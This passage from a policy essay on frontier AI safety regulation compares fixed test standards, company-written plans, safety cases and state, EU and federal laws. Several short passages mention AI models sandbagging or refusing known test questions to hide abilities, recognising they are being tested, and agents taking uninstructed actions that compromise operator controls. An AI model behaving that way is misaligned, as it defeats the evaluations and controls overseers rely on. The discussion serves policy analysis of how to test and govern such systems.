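A ban on sales would also come too late for some risks, since a company can use a model internally before selling it. To cover those risks, a law would have to require compliance before training or internal use.

Even so, Holtman's argument is a good answer to the claim that prescriptive standards are impossible until the science matures. A government can write such a standard now if it is prepared to let uncertainty count against the developer. Whether it should do so depends on how much benefit it is willing to give up while researchers work on the tests.

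### Keeping a fixed test useful

A test that works this year may not work next year. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which gained a new underlying model and the ability to process and create images in less than a year. The paper argues that an audit standard suitable for the original product would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, for instance when its users gain access to better biological design software. Manheim and colleagues even consider fixed audit standards harmful, because outdated and inconsistent ones multiply.

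Their remedy is a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, as boards do in financial accounting. This would preserve much of the case for prescription, since companies would still have to meet standards written by outsiders. The Chinese standard limits ageing in another way, by requiring testers to update the question banks at least once a month while the pass mark stays at 90%. A fixed revision schedule would also make it harder for a company to get the rules changed just after its model had failed.

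Questions about discrimination are easier to update monthly than tests of laboratory skill, which scarce specialists must write and check. If a revision takes a year, developers may release several models in the meantime. A board could replace individual tasks as soon as they stop being informative, without waiting to revise the whole standard.

Companies may also train their models to do well on the test, much as some carmakers gamed emissions tests. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it. If the official assessment includes the same questions, a high score may only show that the model has learned the answers. Developers benefit from low scores on dangerous-capability tests, so they could train a model to fail or refuse the known questions without removing the underlying ability.

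Keeping the questions secret makes this much harder. A regulator can publish the subjects, scoring method and pass mark but withhold the questions, as an examination board does. The White House has gone further. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework it finalised in August 2026 is confidential, so the public can't tell which standards it asks companies to meet. Semafor notes the criticism that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, though it also suggests that the government has little worth hiding yet. Secret criteria would undo most of the benefits of a common standard, because outsiders couldn't compare developers or identify a breach. Secret questions avoid this problem but don't solve sandbagging, since a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it hasn't seen the questions before.

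A more fundamental worry is that a detailed standard draws attention to whatever its authors managed to measure. Amodei saw this happen with Anthropic's own list of requirements. China's 31 risks include defamation and unfair competition, but none is specifically about help with biological weapons. China addresses that danger in a separate governance framework from 2025. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the framework covers knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and places AI applications for designing pathogens in risk tiers called "major" or "especially major". But staff who spend their time on the 2,000 required questions have less time for dangers those questions don't cover.

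Some supporters of prescription would therefore write detailed rules only for the parts of safety that people already know how to check. Security and incident reporting are the best candidates. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026 for companies that train or test AI agents. They include giving agents as little access as possible, routing their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building ways to stop them quickly. The agencies also defined a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and a near miss, which poses a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A legislature could turn much of this into binding rules. An inspector can check whether a gateway exists, or whether a company reported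 an incident on time, without drawing out the model's full abilities.

Australia is moving toward prescriptive standards. In November its government announced plans for mandatory security controls and rapid incident notification, enforced by a new regulator with significant penalties, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would still maintain and publish their own safety frameworks. The plan prescribes less than the strongest supporters of prescriptive standards want, because strict security rules can protect a dangerous model from theft without settling whether the developer should have built or released it.

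## The case for company-written plans under public minimum requirements

A government can let companies write their own test plans and still decide how much risk is acceptable. Under this arrangement, a public body sets requirements that every plan must meet, reviews each plan, and can punish a company that breaks its own plan. The aim is to use developers' knowledge of their models without letting them write weak plans, which publicity and whistleblowers can do little to prevent.

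### Enforced self-regulation

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this kind of arrangement for industries such as coal mining and drug manufacturing. The government would compel each company to write rules suited to its own operations. Citizens' groups could comment on the draft, and a regulatory agency would either approve it or send it back as too weak. The agency could not approve rules that fell below minimum standards in legislation. Once the rules were approved, breaking them would be an offence.

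The legislature could set the minimum in several ways. For coal mines, it might tell the agency to approve only rules that guaranteed better safety than existing law, or to use the approval process to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. Some limits would not be left to the companies. Braithwaite thought the maximum level of coal dust should be national and non-negotiable, and that any mine unable to meet it should close.

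Companies would also do most of the enforcement. Each would set up an internal compliance group, and government inspectors would mainly check that the group was independent and tough. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime. Suppose an AI developer's approved plan requires a month of elicitation before release, but the chief executive wants to release after a week. The compliance director would have to object, and then report the chief executive to the regulator if the release went ahead.

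Braithwaite relied on insiders because they can inspect more thoroughly than officials can. One American drug company sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. Another company's quality manager secretly added weak batches to the samples to see whether the laboratory would notice. An AI developer's compliance group could similarly check the company's testers by giving them a model trained to hide a dangerous ability.

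The scheme also avoids the choice between vague rules and rigid ones. Braithwaite's example is accounting, where many laws require "true and fair" accounts. Prosecutors struggle to enforce this because a company can nearly always find an expert to defend its methods. But a detailed code that suited both a bank and a manufacturer would be very hard to write. Rules for a single company can be both short and precise, since they only have to fit that company. An agency reviewing AI test plans could likewise reject a promise of "appropriate" testing and ask the developer to name the tests.

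Parts of this scheme already existed in 1982, when American mining companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. In another case, an appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from the specifications in its approved application to sell cars, even though Chrysler argued that the cars still met federal emission limits. If courts treated AI test plans the same way, a developer that skipped a promised test couldn't defend itself by showing that the model turned out to be safe.

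The mining agency's experience also gives some idea of how many staff would be needed to review plans. Its officials could approve most plans in a couple of working days, though an innovative one might take thirty. Frontier AI plans would probably all be innovative. Even if twelve developers each submitted one plan a year, and each took ten times as long to review as the hardest mining plans, the work would occupy only about sixteen people full-time. Recruiting that many people who understand frontier AI well enough would be harder than funding their salaries.

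Braithwaite acknowledged that companies would try to slip loopholes into their rules, and that their lawyers would spend more time on the wording than any official could. He had no satisfactory answer, except that companies also exploit loopholes in government-written rules. He also admitted that nobody could fully guarantee the compliance group's independence, since managers can always make its members' working lives unpleasant. No industry had yet combined privately written rules with privately run enforcement in a complete scheme. His confidence came largely from interviews with more than 200 executives at fifty multinational companies.

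One of the advantages he claimed doesn't apply well to frontier AI. He was willing to let the agency demand more from companies that could comply cheaply and less from others, because this might reduce total pollution or injury. That works for pollution because a clean factory can offset a dirty one, but a careful AI developer can't undo the harm if another company's model helps someone start a pandemic. For the most severe dangers, the public minimum therefore has to be high enough that the risk is tolerable even if every company only just meets it.

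### Starting with principles and adding rules

Someone still has to decide what goes into the minimum, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests doing so separately for each safety practice. It places requirements on a spectrum, from principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to rules that name a test protocol. A requirement should be specific only if people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. Legal certainty is another reason to be specific, and a conflict between companies' interests and the public's usually is too.

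They then ask whether a legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail. The answer depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose interests match the public's, and whether a higher authority can supervise the work.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to the nine practices in the British government's 2023 paper on emerging safety processes. They stress that the method is coarse and that they are quite uncertain about the exact positions.

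| Safety practice | Level of detail for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds | General | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which abilities |
| Dangerous-capability tests and attempts to make models misbehave | General | The methods are immature, and elicitation differs between models |
| Reporting information about models | Specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
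| Security | In between | Details vary by company, but national security experts can help |
| Ways for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in the model itself | Software companies already have well-established programmes |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Other fields have standards that can be adapted |
| Research on risks | General, but more specific on access for outside researchers | Experts disagree about priorities |
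| Preventing and monitoring misuse | General | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checks on training data | General | The risks in the data are poorly understood |

So in 2024 they would have written specific rules for reporting, handling ordinary software flaws and, with some reservations, labelling. Security has probably moved further towards specific rules since then, given the practices for AI agents that NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026. They would still keep the rules general for the two practices at the top of the table, which make up most of a company's test plan.

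Anthropic objects to writing tests into statute. Schuett and colleagues go further and would also keep regulations and voluntary standards general, because the best way to draw out one model's abilities may not work on another. Any standing board that revises the tests would face this problem, however often it meets. But Schuett and colleagues do see room for a requirement that names the types of ability to test, involves independent evaluators, and makes the results count in release decisions. Such a requirement would be a useful public minimum even though it prescribes no protocol.

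Generally worded requirements can still be closely enforced. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to have powers to investigate developers and correct their practices, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. Independent evaluators would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would give much of the checking to competing private bodies under government supervision. Schuett and colleagues also want governments to urgently build their own expertise, and expect the requirements to become more specific as good practices emerge.

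Their proposal rests on seven assumptions:

1. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks are changing quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
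7. Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The last is easy to accept, since there are few companies and most are rich. The fourth has become more plausible, given that Anthropic cited pressure from competitors when it loosened its policy in 2026. But it doesn't clearly favour either approach. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company with bad incentives may exploit the freedom that principles allow, or it may follow the letter of a rule while looking for loopholes.

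Amodei's change of position and SecureBio's discovery of the flaw in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards have weakened the first and third arguments. Outsiders can evidently do more than criticize a finished plan.

The proposal depends most on the sixth assumption. Schuett and colleagues consider it "significantly easier" to assess a safety practice than to specify one. That is true in many fields, and an editor, for example, can spot a bad chapter without being able to write a good one. But a reviewer of an AI test plan has to notice what is missing from it. If regulators don't know how much elicitation a model needs, they will struggle to write a rule about it and will find it nearly as hard to tell whether a company's plan includes enough.

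The gradual move towards rules could also stall. Companies will have invested in their own plans and may argue that the science is still immature. American nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles, though they began with more expertise than the industry because the technology came from the military. To keep the move going, a legislature could set dates on which the regulator must decide which requirements are ready to be made specific.

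### Making the developer prove its case

The evidence a reviewer sees often won't settle whether a model is dangerous, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, weak evidence leads to release. A safety case puts the burden on the developer instead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer presents a convincing argument that it is safe enough.

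OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent on inconclusive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A regulator that had to prove this risk could not have required those safeguards. Under a safety case, by contrast, OpenAI would have needed either good evidence that the agent could not give such help or an argument that its safeguards were sufficient.

A safety case states an objective, argues that the system meets it, gives evidence for each step of the argument, and defines the conditions under which the argument holds. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below one in ten million per year. No developer could show this from experience alone, because by a common statistical rule of thumb, 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of operation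 without such an event.

In the illustration, the developer therefore makes an "inability" argument, which is the simplest kind. Experts identify abilities that a model would need to cause such harm, and tests show that the model lacks them. The developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and has to write a new safety case once the model's improvements exceed that margin. This argument no longer works for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates High for biology. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to establish this reliably for much more capable systems.

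A safety case also requires a company to justify its plan, not just follow it. A developer might run every test in its safety framework, find that its model falls below every threshold, and still have no good reason for where it set the thresholds. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why a model below them is safe enough, which makes a weak plan harder to defend.

Buhl and colleagues prefer this approach to precise commitments when nobody can say in advance what testing or safeguards would be adequate. They expect this to be common with more capable models, because people understand those models poorly and safeguards change quickly. A framework could then require safeguards "sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk", and the company would use its safety case to show that its particular safeguards are sufficient. Where people do know what works, the argument for flexibility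 is weaker, and a safety case can simply include the results of a required test.

Holtman's rule for European standards also counts uncertainty against the developer, but it relies on a committee to find a way of showing that a product is safe. A safety case lets the developer propose one, so a slow committee is less likely to block a safe model. However, it also gives a well-staffed company that strongly wants to release its model the chance to write a persuasive document about it.

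Critics of safety cases in other industries have similarly warned that a case can create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. According to Buhl and colleagues, there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A safety case also shifts the burden of proof only if someone outside the company can reject it.

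### How much freedom to allow

Economists have a standard model for deciding how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something different. It goes back to Bengt Holmström, whose papers include *On The Theory of Delegation*. In *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, Melumad and Shibano (1991) studied regulatory and political relationships of this kind, in which the party in charge can't pay the informed party to reveal the truth and can only limit the informed party's choices.

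Suppose the right strictness for a test plan is a number *t* between 0 and 1. A stricter plan might, for example, require safeguards at a lower test score. The public body thinks every value of *t* is equally likely. The company knows *t* but prefers a plan that is less strict by *b*, so it would choose *t* − *b*. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the right strictness and the actual strictness, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

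If the public body writes a fixed rule, its best choice is 1/2, the average value of *t*. The average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the company full discretion, the plan is always too lax by *b*, and the loss is *b*².

The third option is discretion with a minimum. The company can choose any strictness at or above the minimum, and the best minimum is *b*. With that minimum, the company will choose exactly *b* whenever *t* is less than 2*b*. In those cases *t* averages *b*, so the minimum is right on average. In all other cases the company chooses *t* − *b*, as before.

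When *t* is below 2*b*, the gap is *t* − *b*, and integrating its square from 0 to 2*b* gives (2/3)*b*³. When *t* is above 2*b*, which happens with probability 1 − 2*b*, the loss is *b*², which contributes *b*² − 2*b*³. The expected loss is the sum of the two, *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, for *b* up to 1/2.

| Company's bias (*b*) | Loss under a fixed rule | Loss under full discretion | Loss with a minimum at *b* |
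|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, so that the company wants nearly what the public wants, full discretion is much better than a fixed rule and adding a minimum hardly matters. The minimum is most useful at a bias of about 0.29, where full discretion and the fixed rule are equally bad. At 0.3, full discretion is slightly worse than the fixed rule, but discretion with a minimum is much better than either. At 0.5, the minimum has risen to 1/2 and the company never wants to exceed it, so it is the same as a fixed rule.

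The public body won't know *b* exactly, but a minimum that is somewhat too low or too high can still help. If the bias is 0.3, the loss is 0.063 with a minimum of 0.1, which is too low, and 0.069 with a minimum of 0.5, which is too high. Both losses are higher than the 0.054 under the ideal minimum, but lower than the loss under a fixed rule or full discretion.

A minimum of 1/2 is also preferable to a fixed rule of 1/2. The company will exceed the minimum only when the right strictness is more than *b* above 1/2, and its choice is then closer to the right strictness than the rule would have been. In this model, a regulator who has worked out a sensible fixed requirement therefore loses nothing by letting companies be stricter.

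Companies may prefer this arrangement too. At a bias of 0.3, the company's loss, measured from its preferred strictness, is 0.173 under the fixed rule and 0.072 with the minimum. But Melumad and Shibano show that if the two sides disagree enough, allowing communication helps the party in charge and harms the informed party. Companies are the informed party here, so their opposition is weak evidence that an arrangement is bad for the public.

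### When the company doesn't know either

The model so far assumes that the company knows exactly how strict its plan should be. In 2023, though, the difficulties with tests that Karnofsky described were mostly as hard for companies as for regulators. If the company has only an estimate of *t*, with a mean squared error of *s*, the loss under full discretion is *b*² + *s*, because the estimation error adds to the effect of bias.

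Discretion now beats the fixed rule only if *s* is less than 1/12 − *b*². With a bias of 0.1, the limit is 0.073. The public's uncertainty about *t* is 0.083, so the company only has to know a little more than the public. With a bias of 0.2, the limit falls to 0.043, so the company has to remove nearly half of the uncertainty. Above a bias of about 0.29, full discretion is worse than the fixed rule even if the company knows *t* exactly.

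Immature science weakens the case for both approaches. It makes prescribed tests less reliable, but it also weakens the reason for giving the company discretion, which is that the company knows more than a regulator could find out. That gap may be small for a new danger that neither has studied. A public minimum still helps, because a company that doesn't know much about a danger has little to lose by giving up some discretion over how to test for it.

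### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is conduct that the public body can't see. In the model, the public body can observe how strict the company's plan is. In practice, a company could adopt a strict threshold and then spend too little time on elicitation, so that its AI system never reaches the threshold in testing. Suppose the bias and the minimum are both 0.3, but weak testing can make the plan 0.2 less strict than it looks. The minimum then has the effect of a minimum of 0.1, and the loss rises from 0.054 to 0.063. If the company can hide more than this, the loss can rise to 0.090, the same as with no minimum.

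A fixed rule has the same problem if the company runs the test itself. Either way, the public minimum needs to cover both how the company tests and where it sets the threshold, and someone has to check. *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024) studies delegation when the informed party's effort matters, and minimum requirements are among the best arrangements there too.

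The model also assumes that the company gets its information without expense or effort, whereas a developer has to pay for good tests and may prefer not to learn that its AI system is dangerous. Economists have found that when information takes money or effort to acquire, it can help to forbid the choice that the party who could acquire it would make if it learned nothing. For a developer, that choice might be to release a system because brief testing found no problem. A rule that brief testing can never justify a release would give the developer a reason to investigate. Safety cases have a similar effect, since a company that hasn't looked for a danger has no evidence to present.

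Squared error also treats a plan that is too strict as equally bad as one that is too lax by the same amount, which is clearly wrong for a danger that could kill millions. Suppose instead that laxity is nine times as bad as excessive strictness. The best minimum then triples, from *b* to 3*b*, and the best fixed rule rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A company with a bias of 0.1 should still have some discretion, since the loss is 0.066 with the minimum, 0.090 with full discretion and 0.188 with the fixed rule. But discretion now loses all its value at a bias of 0.25 rather than 0.5, and at about 0.09 if laxity is a hundred times as bad.

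High stakes therefore favour a high minimum and leave less room for company judgment. But the model assumes that a stricter requirement is always safer, so this result doesn't show that regulators can write a good rule. A real test plan has many parts, and a rule can be too strict about one and too lax about another. For example, a regulator could set a very strict limit on virology scores and still miss a model that gives dangerous help with laboratory work.

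The company's bias can also vary. It may be largest when a model is dangerous, because safeguards then cost the most and a pause would hurt the company most. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) derives the best set of permitted choices when the bias varies in this way, and the conditions under which familiar arrangements are best. A single minimum is sometimes not the best arrangement. If the bias changes sharply enough, the public may do better by offering only two levels of strictness, which would stop the company from lowering its choice a little at a time. Hazard levels like those used for biology laboratories have a similar advantage.

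## How much current laws and proposals leave to companies

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and all of them let developers write their own test plans. The laws differ in what a plan must contain and in whether anyone outside the company can reject it as too weak. The US federal government also reviews new models, using criteria it has not published.

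| Regime | Who chooses the tests | What the plan must contain | Who judges whether it is adequate | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer | Its approach to ten topics | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The same topics, "in detail" | The developer, though a state office can make rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
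| Illinois, SB 315 (plans and audits from January 2028) | The developer | The same topics | The developer; an auditor checks compliance | The same as in New York |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | The developer, to a "state of the art" standard | Risk tiers, test methods, safeguards and reasons why the risk is acceptable | The developer first, then the European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
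| US federal review | Not public | Not public | The administration | Reportedly, a blocked release |

### What California requires

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers, whose revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have to write a safety framework. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could therefore train a frontier model without publishing a test plan. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

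The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

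A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, applying safeguards, reviewing the safeguards before release or extensive internal use, using outside assessors, protecting the model from theft and deciding when to revise the framework.

The act doesn't specify a test, a score or a safeguard for any of these topics. A developer's plan for managing biological weapons risk might be to ask each model twenty questions about virology and, if it answers all of them correctly, have senior managers meet to consider whether it needs more safeguards. This plan has a test, a threshold and a procedure. The developer would break the law if it skipped the questions or the meeting, but apparently not if its managers met for ten minutes and released the model unchanged.

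The developer can also change its framework without anyone's consent, and the act doesn't rule out a change prompted by a model's test results. It must review the framework at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a model answered all twenty questions, the developer could abolish the managers' meeting the next day, release the model the day after, and publish the new version and its justification weeks later. A court might hold that the previously published version still applied at release, since the act requires developers to comply with the framework they publish, but the text doesn't settle the point.

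Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

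The act also protects whistleblowers responsible for managing these risks if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has fully followed a weak plan.

The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much every 26 minutes. The act itself gives the state no power to stop a release, so a developer that expects another week of testing to cost it more than $1 million has little financial reason to fear the fine. It may worry more about bad publicity and later lawsuits.

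Legislators considered tougher versions. Amendments described in a California Assembly committee analysis would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a start date that would have given the small AI audit industry time to grow. According to another analysis, for the California Legislature, the maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million.

### A plan to do almost nothing

ARI, which wants binding federal standards, argues that SB 53 allows a large company to announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The act does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model it has already released. ARI also objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

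The first claim may go slightly too far if taken literally. The act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a statement that the company has no such protocols might not qualify. But the plan with twenty questions is not much better, and it probably would qualify.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) offer a reply to ARI in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how to implement SB 53. They argue that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, as the California Report had recommended. In the meantime, it lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. They call this a "critical first step" that should not be the last. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the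 advisory group to OpenAI, all organisations with a stake in the law.

This is a good defence against the objection that SB 53 would make a poor permanent standard, since its defenders don't want it to be one. It is less convincing as a defence of weak plans, because they also produce weak evidence. A developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes under its own framework, so one that tests its model with just twenty questions has only those results to report. The public would learn that the company does very little testing, which is useful, but not whether the model is dangerous.

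Better implementation could help. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among California's early choices, and they want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. However, the act gives no agency general power to make rules about what a framework contains, so California would have to rely on guidance or on the attorney general's choice of cases.

### New York's retreat and the Illinois audit

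New York came closer to regulating the models themselves. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). ARI cited the bill's requirement that safety protocols be reasonable as an example of what SB 53 lacked.

The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is much closer to California's law than the original was, and no longer bans dangerous releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party audits and whistleblower protections among the other provisions removed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human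 Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

The amended act still goes further than California's in a few ways. Developers must describe their approach to the ten topics "in detail". They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. Large developers pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, and it must agree before a developer can report on internal use less often than every three months.

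The office could probably use these powers to decide what "in detail" means. It might require each plan to state how many questions the developer asks, how long it spends on elicitation and which scores trigger which safeguards. That would make weak plans easier to recognise, but the act doesn't expressly allow the office to reject a plan because its tests are too easy. Large developers can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, so the requirement amounts to registration rather than safety licensing.

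Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with an AI safety law of this kind and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with experts in frontier model safety and must get access to unredacted documents, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

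The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

These audits should catch a company that skips a promised test, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to discover. But the developer with twenty virology questions could get a clean report. The auditor would check that the developer had asked the questions and held the meeting. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the questions could reveal a dangerous model, or whether the developer should have released the model.

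The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it. The comparison is fair, but it also shows SB 315's limits. An investor who reads a worrying prospectus can decline to buy the shares, but someone who stops using a model because of a worrying audit can still be harmed by a pandemic that somebody else starts with its help.

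Dunne (2026) sees the three state laws as apparently coordinated, with California requiring transparency, New York creating an oversight office and Illinois requiring an audit. A developer active in all three states will eventually have to publish a plan, explain it to an office with rulemaking powers and pay someone to check that it followed the plan. Even together, the laws don't expressly give anyone outside the company the job of deciding whether the plan is good enough. Other states may copy this structure, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

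### The European code of practice

European officials do have that job. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. A code of practice published by the European Commission in July 2025 sets out a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined.

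The code's safety and security chapter lets developers choose their own tests but attaches conditions. Each signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory sets its own risk tiers, but they must be measurable, and it must justify them and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must not go ahead.

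Evaluations must also at least match the state of the art, and testers must draw out the model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could. The developer must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The developer with twenty virology questions would have trouble here, because it would have to make something close to a safety case. It would have to explain to the Commission's AI Office why a model that answers nineteen of the questions is safe enough, and why it didn't use the harder tests that other companies run.

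The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

Even so, the European system gives companies considerable freedom. A developer generally has to send the AI Office a report on a new model by the time it goes on the market, but it doesn't need the office's approval first, so millions of people may be using the model while officials are still reading the report. The standard also depends on the state of the art. If one company develops a much better biology test, its competitors may have to match it. Officials have less to compare companies with if they all test poorly. European technical standards could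 eventually supply more specific methods, if the committees writing them can agree.

### Federal review on unpublished criteria

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called "an important step forward". The White House's testing framework remains confidential, and its September accord with AI executives relies largely on voluntary measures.

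The review may be stricter in practice than that suggests. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* asserts that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI doesn't name the models or give evidence, and it is campaigning for published standards, so the claim needs confirmation. It could still be true under a voluntary accord, because a company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that buys its products and could regulate it later.

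SB 53 lets Californians read a developer's plan but doesn't let officials stop a release. If ARI is right, federal officials can in effect stop one, using a test the public can't read. A developer that has to wait therefore can't show that it has met a published standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a dangerous model, overlooked one or favoured a competitor. Companies can't design their next model to meet criteria they may not know in full, and researchers can't point out mistakes in the tests.

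### Three proposals for who should decide

ARI, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. All three would keep company-written safety frameworks and add more outside testing than the states require. The plans differ mainly on who would make the final decision.

| Proposal | Who chooses the tests | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | Could the government stop a release? |
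|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | The developer, subject to federal standards; government examiners also test | A federal regulator | Yes, including by emergency order |
| Anthropic | The developer, with an independent evaluator making its own assessment | The developer and the evaluator; an agency acts on their findings | Yes, under the options it sets out |
| OpenAI | The developer, and CAISI for the most capable models | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | No |

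ARI would have a regulator set minimum standards for every framework. For each area of risk, a developer would have to explain how it tests, why its methods are sufficient, which results trigger safeguards and when it will notify the government. The areas include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. The rules would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, whatever their revenue. They would therefore cover the start-up that SB 53 largely exempts.

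ARI separates checking whether a company follows its framework from checking whether the framework is adequate. Accredited private organisations could eventually help with compliance, but ARI would never delegate the judgment of adequacy, because it is a public policy decision. The regulator could therefore reject the twenty-question plan before the company relied on it. If the regulator and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved it. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a company's work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

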